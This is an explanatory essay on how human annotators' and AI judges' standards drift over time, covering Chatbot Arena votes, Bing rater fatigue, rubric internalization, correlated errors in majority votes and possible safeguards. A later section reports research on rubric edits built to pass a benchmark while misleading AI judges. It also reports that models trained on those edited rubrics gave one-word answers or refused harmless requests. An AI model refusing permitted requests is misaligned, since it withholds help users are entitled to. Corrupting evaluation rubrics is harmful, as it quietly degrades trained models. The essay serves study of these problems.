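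For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast given that the average share was 17.1 percent. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent overall.

Voters' choices between the models were much more stable. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024. Given the margin of error, it could have changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over about seven months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, but that year accounts for only 8 percent of the votes.

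Chen and colleagues explain this with a minimum standard. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it, and otherwise picks the better one. The annotator from the earlier example, whose own scores are 3.2 for A and 4.4 for B, votes for B if their minimum is 4. If their minimum rises to 4.5, they vote "both are bad," although they still think B is better.

The researchers then checked whether people had started asking harder questions. The rise was still 1.57 points a month after allowing for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. They also checked whether companies had changed how they ran a model without changing its version. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points. The rise also continued between changes to the website. The voting records don't include the text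 of the prompts, so nobody could compare verdicts on identical prompts.

A changing pool of voters can't explain all of the rise in "both are bad" votes either. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of these votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is less precise. The records identify voters by network address, so some of those counted as one voter may be several people.

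Newcomers also became harsher. With each passing month, a newcomer's first recorded vote became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad." Newcomers had little or no practice on the site, so repeated rating can't be the main reason. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rise as AI improves in general, including the models they use elsewhere. The average model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of 78 percent against the average model of May 2023, but voters rejected both answers about as often as before (20.6 percent, compared with 19.4).

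This explanation is plausible, but the data don't show which other AI systems each voter had used. We also can't tell from a vote whether the voter had a higher standard or read more closely. The same problem arises in telling whether an annotator has new values or just notices more.

Practice may have played some part. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. But this could also be because picky people are more likely to keep voting.

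Voters' tastes could have changed even though their choices between models stayed stable. If stronger models write answers that are both more insightful and tidier, a voter who stopped caring about insight and started caring about tidiness would still choose the stronger model. The public records include the length of every answer, so a researcher could at least test whether voters' taste for long answers changed over the sixteen months.

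### Tired raters and steady workers

The people who rate search results for Microsoft's Bing read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and pass a test before starting, and Microsoft audits their work. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied several hundred thousand of their ratings of web pages. Raters chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect," which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

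Raters gave almost two points more than average at 2 p.m. and much less between 2 and 6 a.m. Ratings also varied by up to two points with the day of the week. This pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between raters, so harsh raters working at night were not the only cause. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the time of day could determine which one appears better.

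Ratings also rose by 1.09 points for every hour someone worked without a long break. Over the same time, raters became faster and their scores varied less. Thomas and colleagues conclude that raters tend to converge on good scores whatever the page is like, probably because tired people find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check.

A rise this fast can't carry over from one session to the next, because 40 hours of work would then add about 44 points on a 100-point scale. It must mostly disappear when people rest, whereas a change in their values would persist. Raters who give good scores regardless of the page are also following their guidelines less closely, so this drift hardly suggests that they have absorbed the guidelines.

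Drift can also be sudden. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, fell by almost 1.5 points. The change came mainly from raters in a few countries, and new ratings reversed it. A major religious festival had begun at about the same time, so Thomas and colleagues suspect that raters were tired or hungry, but they didn't interview anyone to check.

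*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project, in which three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over several weeks, their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign of inattention.

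If the students had all been absorbing the same definitions, their agreement should have risen, but it didn't. The researchers suggest fatigue and scheduling as the reasons, because the later batches overlapped with deadlines and tests. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students were supposed to work independently, but agreement so close to perfect raises the possibility that they sometimes worked together.

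Crowd workers' accuracy can stay steady on simpler tasks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million annotations from Amazon's online task marketplace, where people described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for descriptions, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for questions and answers, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking. A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last ones with an average error of 3.4 percent.

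The researchers measured accuracy against other workers' majority vote, so they could have missed a shift that everyone shared. To test for this, they had new workers vote on 15,000 of the items six months later, and the result was the same 99.3 percent of the time. That makes a shared shift very unlikely, at least on questions such as whether a dog in a photo is catching a frisbee. People have much more room to change their minds about how warm or tidy an answer should be.

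Hata and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or looser standards for accepting their work. People who already met the standard kept working at their usual level, and people who didn't meet it tended to leave. The standard therefore changed who did the work much more than how anyone did it. An employer who looked only at average quality might have thought the workers were learning.

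### Do people change how much each criterion counts?

Most of this research is about whether scores go up or down. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) also tested whether people changed how much weight they gave each criterion, which is much closer to the question about rubrics. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated two sets of seven research ideas, a median of 23 days apart. One idea, from a published paper, was in both sets. Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and separate scores for eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

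The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, but a change this small could easily be chance (p = 0.121), so it isn't good evidence of a general drift, despite the paper's title. Individual researchers were fairly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

To estimate how much each criterion counted, Zhang and colleagues calculated how well the eight separate scores predicted the overall score, and whether this differed between the two sessions. In simplified form, their model is

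overall score = b₀ + Σ (bₖ + cₖ × session) × xₖ

where xₖ is the score for criterion k, bₖ is its weight in the first session, and cₖ is the change in that weight by the second. The session variable is 0 the first time and 1 the second. None of the eight changes was statistically significant, so the researchers seem to have kept roughly the same priorities.

If an annotator is internalizing the rubric for accuracy, clarity and format, the values of c should show the weight of format rising toward 0.2 and the weight of insight, which the rubric leaves out, falling toward zero.

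The study didn't test this, because nobody told the participants how much each criterion should count. They also used the criteria on only 14 ideas, while annotators may use theirs on thousands of answers. With 63 people and eight related criteria, the study could easily have missed a small change. But the method would work on annotators if they chose their overall scores freely. If the employer calculates the overall score from the rubric, the weights will match the rubric from the first day, and we can't learn anything about the annotator from them.

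Zhang and colleagues also used the repeated idea to test whether adjusting an AI system had improved its choices. Between the sessions, they adjusted the system to choose ideas that matched the participants' first ratings. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score for the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44. After they subtracted each person's own change on the repeated idea, no gain was left, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest one.

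### Five causes and the patterns they predict

Several causes could be at work in the same set of ratings, but each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Faster and more uniform scores, with recovery after rest | Compare the start and end of each session |
| Rising expectations | Lower scores for unchanged work, among people with and without a rubric, but much the same choices between pairs | Have people without a rubric judge the same old answers |
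| Changing pool | A different average, though individuals stay the same | Follow the same people, including those who leave |
| Edited guidelines | A jump soon after the new version appears, in the direction of the edit | Compare the date of the jump with the date of the edit |
| Internalization | A gradual move toward the rubric's own weights, greater with more use, which remains after rest and when nobody is checking | Use unchecked choices between answers on which the rubric and the person's earlier judgment differ |

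Bing's rise within each session fits fatigue, and the Chatbot Arena results fit rising expectations. Hata and colleagues' experiment shows how strict standards can change who is in the pool. None of these studies found the pattern in the last row, but they weren't looking for it.

Even a gradual move toward the rubric's weights doesn't show that annotators' values have changed if it appears only in the scores they are paid to give. New annotators often misread a rubric and apply it better after a few weeks of corrections, so their scores would move steadily toward its weights as they learned to comply.

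The choice of test material matters because many answers reveal nothing about internalization. In the model of a partial shift, λ is how far a person has moved from their own judgment, V, toward the rubric score, S. If ΔV and ΔS are the amounts by which A beats B on each, the log-odds of choosing A are

(1 − λ)ΔV + λΔS = ΔV + λ(ΔS − ΔV)

When the rubric and the person's own judgment favor A by the same amount, the last term is zero, and the person's choices are the same for any λ. For the original answers A and B, ΔV is −1.2 and ΔS is 0.6, so the log-odds are −1.2 + 1.8λ, and the choices depend on λ.

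Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 23 percent of the time at first and 35 percent a year later. They may have moved a third of the way toward the rubric, or they may have stopped paying attention, so that every difference between answers counts half as much as before. Pairs on which the annotator's original preferences and the rubric agree are still useful as a control, because fatigue or carelessness would make choices on those pairs more random too.

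A second pair, on which ΔV and ΔS are both 0.6, can separate these explanations. The annotator would originally choose the better answer in this pair 65 percent of the time. That figure should stay the same if they have moved toward the rubric, but fall to 57 percent if they are paying less attention.

### Could existing data settle the question?

None of the datasets described here allows this test. Chatbot Arena's voters had no rubric to move toward. Bing's raters and the exam markers had written criteria, but the studies contain only the scores they gave while applying them. Zhang and colleagues estimated people's own weights but had no official weights to compare them with.

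Public datasets of human feedback on AI aren't much better suited to testing for internalization. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may shift annotators' preferences, and explain why this is hard to test. The datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a date. They don't reliably identify who made each choice, and they usually don't record what that person had seen before or how long they had been working. A test for internalization would need all of this information, as well as every version of the rubric.

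The companies that employ annotators probably already have most of the data needed to answer this question. They would need to add a few unscored comparisons each month, beginning before an annotator first sees the rubric. The rubric could conflict with the annotator's early choices on half of these pairs and match them on the other half. A separate group of people who never use the rubric could judge the same pairs, so that researchers could subtract any change in taste that both groups share. Chen and colleagues used a similar correction for Chatbot Arena. After they subtracted the trend in other models' results, the average monthly rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

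Companies also revise their guidelines, which changes raters' rubrics much as the swap proposed earlier would. If a new version stops giving points for format, companies could use the unscored comparisons to check whether raters who had shifted toward tidy answers still prefer them.

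## If annotators absorb the rubric, is their feedback worse?

Suppose a company ran those checks and found that its annotators had come to prefer tidy answers. Whether their feedback would be worse depends on how the company uses it. Annotators who share the company's standard are good at applying it to thousands of new answers, but they are much less useful for judging the standard itself, because their ratings will tend to contain the same errors as the rubric.

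### What the feedback is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Designers who disagree with a verdict can overrule it. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

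Annotators can also supply evidence that the designers don't already have. It may be about facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about other people's views, such as whether a community would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts an early Anthropic project in this category because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement.

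In the third role, annotators have authority of their own, so designers have a reason to follow even decisions they think are mistaken, much as people accept a vote they lost. Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature. They would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

The examples in the table are Coyne's. The last column applies the distinction to rubrics.

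| Role | Example | If annotators absorb the company's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Helps, if the rubric captures what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | Is the medication dose correct? | Any error in the rubric becomes an error they all share |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Answers move from the community's view toward the company's |
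| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | The public's decision becomes partly the company's own |

Even when annotators extend a rubric to cases it doesn't cover, they are working from a simplified version of what the designers want. The designers may care about insight, for example, but leave it out because they can't define it. An annotator who has absorbed the rubric will then pick the answer that fits it best, even if someone who understands the designers would pick a more insightful one.

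The harm is greater when the company wants evidence about the rubric itself. Suppose it suspects that its rubric undervalues insight, and asks its annotators simply whether A or B is better. In the earlier model, annotators who have moved halfway toward the rubric choose B 57 percent of the time, down from 77 percent, so the problem would look much smaller than it is. Annotators who now judge exactly as the rubric does usually choose A, and the company would conclude that its rubric had been right.

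When annotators have authority, the company's ordinary checks are a problem even if nobody absorbs the rubric. Coyne argues that annotators' authority comes from their independence, which the company suppresses when it chooses people who agree with the designers, calibrates them with worked examples or overrules them. If annotators also absorbed the rubric, they would partly repeat the company's own preferences, yet the company might tell the public that ordinary people had decided how its model behaves. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and warns that responsibility for harm may then seem to pass from the company to the annotators.

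### What shared standards are good for

Without a shared standard, two similar answers can get different verdicts just because different people rated them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much detailed guidelines help. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition.

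Annotators with the detailed guidelines agreed 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for those giving their personal view. Their scores on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, were 0.78 and 0.20. The short definition didn't help (a kappa of 0.15), so it seems guidelines have to be thorough to make people consistent.

This kind of consistency is partly a matter of fairness. If a social media company removes hateful posts, whether a user's post stays up shouldn't depend on who checks it. Röttger and colleagues also cite research in which targeted instructions reduced, but didn't eliminate, racial bias in hate speech labels.

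Written guidelines also let outsiders see which standard a company uses and object to it. This is harder when nobody knows which guideline led to which label, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually record this. Recording it would make labels easier to audit, but it would add work, and annotators may pick a label first and then look for a guideline to match, as Lumley's exam raters seem to have done with their scale.

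Agreement can also come from a rubric's layout. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large test of narrative writing and found that the rubric's grid design produced scoring patterns that people would usually take for a halo effect. Two raters who use the same grid could therefore agree partly because its design influences them in the same way.

Annotators can provide all of these benefits by following the guidelines carefully, without adopting them as their own values. Internalizing the guidelines could even make the labels harder to audit. If a company stopped giving points for format but its annotators still preferred tidy answers, the written rubric would no longer describe the standard they were applying.

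### How shared mistakes limit a majority

Companies often collect several verdicts on the same item and use the majority verdict, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a shared rubric can keep mistakes from cancelling out.

Suppose five annotators each pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

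10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time.

Now suppose all five absorb a rubric that misleads them on 20 percent of items, perhaps those where the tidier answer is worse. They are right only 10 percent of the time on these items and 85 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still (0.2 × 0.10) + (0.8 × 0.85) = 70 percent. But the majority is right less than 1 percent of the time on the misleading items and about 97 percent of the time on the others, which makes it right about 78 percent of the time overall.

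| | Independent mistakes | Shared rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one annotator | 70% | 70% |
| How often two annotators agree | 58% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 5 | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 25 | 98% | 80% |
| Limit as the group grows | 100% | 80% |

Adding annotators can't lift the majority above 80 percent, because a larger group is only more certain to get the misleading items wrong.

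The annotators agree more often on the misleading items (82 percent) than on the others (74.5 percent), so if the employer discarded items with low agreement, it would tend to keep the bad verdicts. The employer would probably think the rubric had worked, since overall agreement has gone up from 58 to 76 percent.

An employer who uses the usual checks and removes annotators for disagreeing with the others would also remove the wrong person. For example, a newcomer who hasn't absorbed the rubric might be right 70 percent of the time on every kind of item. The newcomer would be as accurate as the others on average, but would agree with each of them only 58 percent of the time, while they would agree with one another 76 percent of the time.

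The 80 percent limit is an instance of a general result. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence isn't misleading. Keeping people apart doesn't remove this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, and the causes include shared concepts and a shared methodology. Annotators who never meet but have all absorbed one rubric would share both.

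*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two of them being right. In the illustration γ is about 0.43, so the five annotators are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more annotators could not raise that above about 2.3.

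A shared rubric can still be worth having if it rarely misleads people. With the same accuracy on each kind of item, five annotators who share a rubric do as well as five independent ones when the rubric misleads them on about 14 percent of items. With 25 annotators, that figure falls below 2 percent, because large groups of independent annotators are so much more accurate than small ones. Shared mistakes therefore do more harm when a company collects many verdicts on each item.

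Nobody seems to have measured γ for annotators who have absorbed a rubric, but researchers have measured similar correlations between AI models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80 percent of the time. With the range of correlations found between open-weight models from different families, a majority vote would still be wrong 21 to 90 percent as often as a single agent, however many agents voted. In the illustration, the figure is two thirds, because the error rate falls only from 30 percent to 20 percent.

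There is also direct evidence that agreement can rise without accuracy improving. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI judges from three companies score news summaries, then rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. The judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, of medical and general conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

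### Rubric edits that mislead AI judges

A rubric can also pass a company's tests and still mislead the judges that use it. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that follow a written rubric to choose the better of two answers. Developers usually test an edited rubric on a benchmark, a set of answer pairs for which they know people's preferences, and then use it on other material. The researchers looked for edits that would pass the benchmark but make the judge less accurate elsewhere.

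In the worst case, the judge had to choose the less harmful answer. Its accuracy rose from 68.6 to 70.6 percent on the benchmark but fell 27.9 percentage points on the other material, from 82.6 to 54.7 percent. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. Reading the rubrics wouldn't have revealed the problem, because people who compared them without knowing which was which tended to prefer the edited version.

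Less deliberate editing did much less damage. With the same judge, rewrites that used no feedback on performance lowered accuracy on the other material by 2.1 to 4.7 points in four tests. Edits aimed only at improving the benchmark score lowered that accuracy by up to 4.7 points in three tests and raised it by 2.4 points in the fourth. Someone trying to do damage could therefore cause a 27.9-point drop, but a few points is a better guess for an honest mistake.

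A model trained on the judge's choices learns these shifts, just as a model learns from annotators' choices. If an edited rubric makes a judge favor shorter answers, the trained model will tend to write short answers, even to questions that weren't in any of the pairs. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the trained model gave one-word answers where the user needed a brief explanation. In another, it refused harmless requests because the rubric had treated refusal as the safest response.

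The researchers trained some models on labels from the edited rubrics and others on labels from the originals. When both were trained and tested on the kind of material where the judge had become less accurate, the model from the edited rubric won only about 40 percent of comparisons. A vote among three different AI judges recovered just 0.1 to 3.7 points of the lost accuracy, as we would expect if judges who share a rubric also share its mistakes.

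None of this shows that people internalize rubrics. The judge's parameters never changed, and it received the rubric again for every comparison. If the researchers had restored the original rubric, the original verdicts would have returned. This is closer to compliance than to a change in values. Ding and colleagues use "internalized" to describe bias in the models trained on the judge's labels, not in the judge.

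Instructions can also get into training data through human workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets in which crowdworkers had written test questions and other examples for AI models. The workers often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, so those patterns were overrepresented in the data. But they were following those instructions at the time, so this too could be compliance.

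A bad rubric can therefore damage a model even if no annotator's values change. If annotators internalize the rubric, the damage could also continue after the company corrects it and spread to tasks that never used it, including those meant to check the rubric.

### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

An easy precaution is to ask annotators for an overall verdict before they score any criteria. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, conclude that raters who must give both kinds of score should give the overall one first. However, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two orders when people applied very simple rules, so the benefit may depend on the rubric.

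At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, comparing two outputs before scoring them would take only about a fifth longer than scoring alone, or less if the annotator doesn't have to reread the outputs. Comparing first keeps the rubric on the screen from influencing the overall verdict, but an annotator who has already absorbed the rubric will still use it.

The company shouldn't penalize annotators when their overall preference differs from their rubric scores, or they will learn to make the two match. The difference is useful information, because an annotator who says response B is better but scores A higher may have noticed something the rubric leaves out.

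A free-text field lets annotators describe what the rubric leaves out. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this at OpenAI with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants first ranked four AI answers to a prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, one participant wanted examples of places that had tried it.

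The resulting criteria did reflect some of what people wanted. When the researchers used them to score new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60 percent of the time. This held for both returning participants and people who had never seen the criteria. The researchers didn't test whether the field keeps annotators alert to missing qualities, and they warn that ready-made criteria may anchor people's responses.

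Free text also takes work to use, because somebody has to read it and decide what to change. Hitzig and colleagues used AI models to help clean the data, and removed criteria that were too subjective to apply. That process might remove a comment that an answer "sees what the question is really about". Asking for reasons can also change people's preferences, as the poster experiment showed, so the free-text field should come after the overall verdict.

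Annotators who are new to the rubric can provide a more independent check, but including a few of them in a vote may not make it more accurate. In the illustration, replacing two of the five rubric-trained annotators with newcomers who are right 70 percent of the time on every item leaves the majority's accuracy at 78 percent, because the three trained annotators still outvote them on most of the misleading items.

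It would be better to collect a separate majority from five newcomers and compare it with the trained group's. The two majorities would disagree on about 83 percent of the misleading items and 18 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 items, someone would have to review about 310, and just over half of those would be misleading items. This doubles the cost of annotation even before the review, so a company would probably do it only for a sample. The company would also have to replace the newcomers regularly, since they could absorb the rubric too if they went on to use it.

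Repeated reference items cost much less. A company could use the regular unscored comparisons described earlier and, as in the Chatbot Arena study, correct for any general trend. Ordinary gold items won't work for this because their approved answers come from the rubric, so an annotator who absorbs the rubric will do better on them.

Reference items also protect only the kind of material they cover. Ding and colleagues reduced the damage in three of their four tests by requiring edited rubrics to pass a second benchmark as well, but in the worst case the full 27.9-point drop remained. A company that uses health questions as its reference items might miss a shift in how annotators judge legal answers.

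Involving annotators in writing the criteria could also help. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, people who had chosen a strategy themselves were less likely to confuse it with its measure. Annotators may also know which qualities a draft rubric misses. However, Nguyen's account of value swamping suggests that people can become more attached to a standard they helped to write. No study seems to have tested which effect is stronger among annotators. Annotators would also have to be paid for their time in meetings.

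Involvement doesn't automatically give annotators authority, either. OpenAI collected views from about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules as a result. It declined other changes, partly for practical reasons. By Coyne's definition, these views were closer to evidence than to authority, because the company remained free to reject them.

If a company can afford only one of these safeguards, having both trained annotators and outsiders judge the same reference items seems the best value. It costs relatively little and can detect a shift that all the trained annotators share. Asking annotators for an overall verdict before they score is also cheap enough to do routinely, though there is little evidence for it.

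Coyne recommends a more thorough solution: dividing annotation into separate tasks and choosing people and checks to suit each one. A company could train one group closely on its rubric for tone and format, ask independent experts about drug doses, and ask a representative sample of the public about political questions. If the first group absorbed the rubric, it would do little harm, because nobody would rely on them for independent evidence. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each group's verdicts should count in training.
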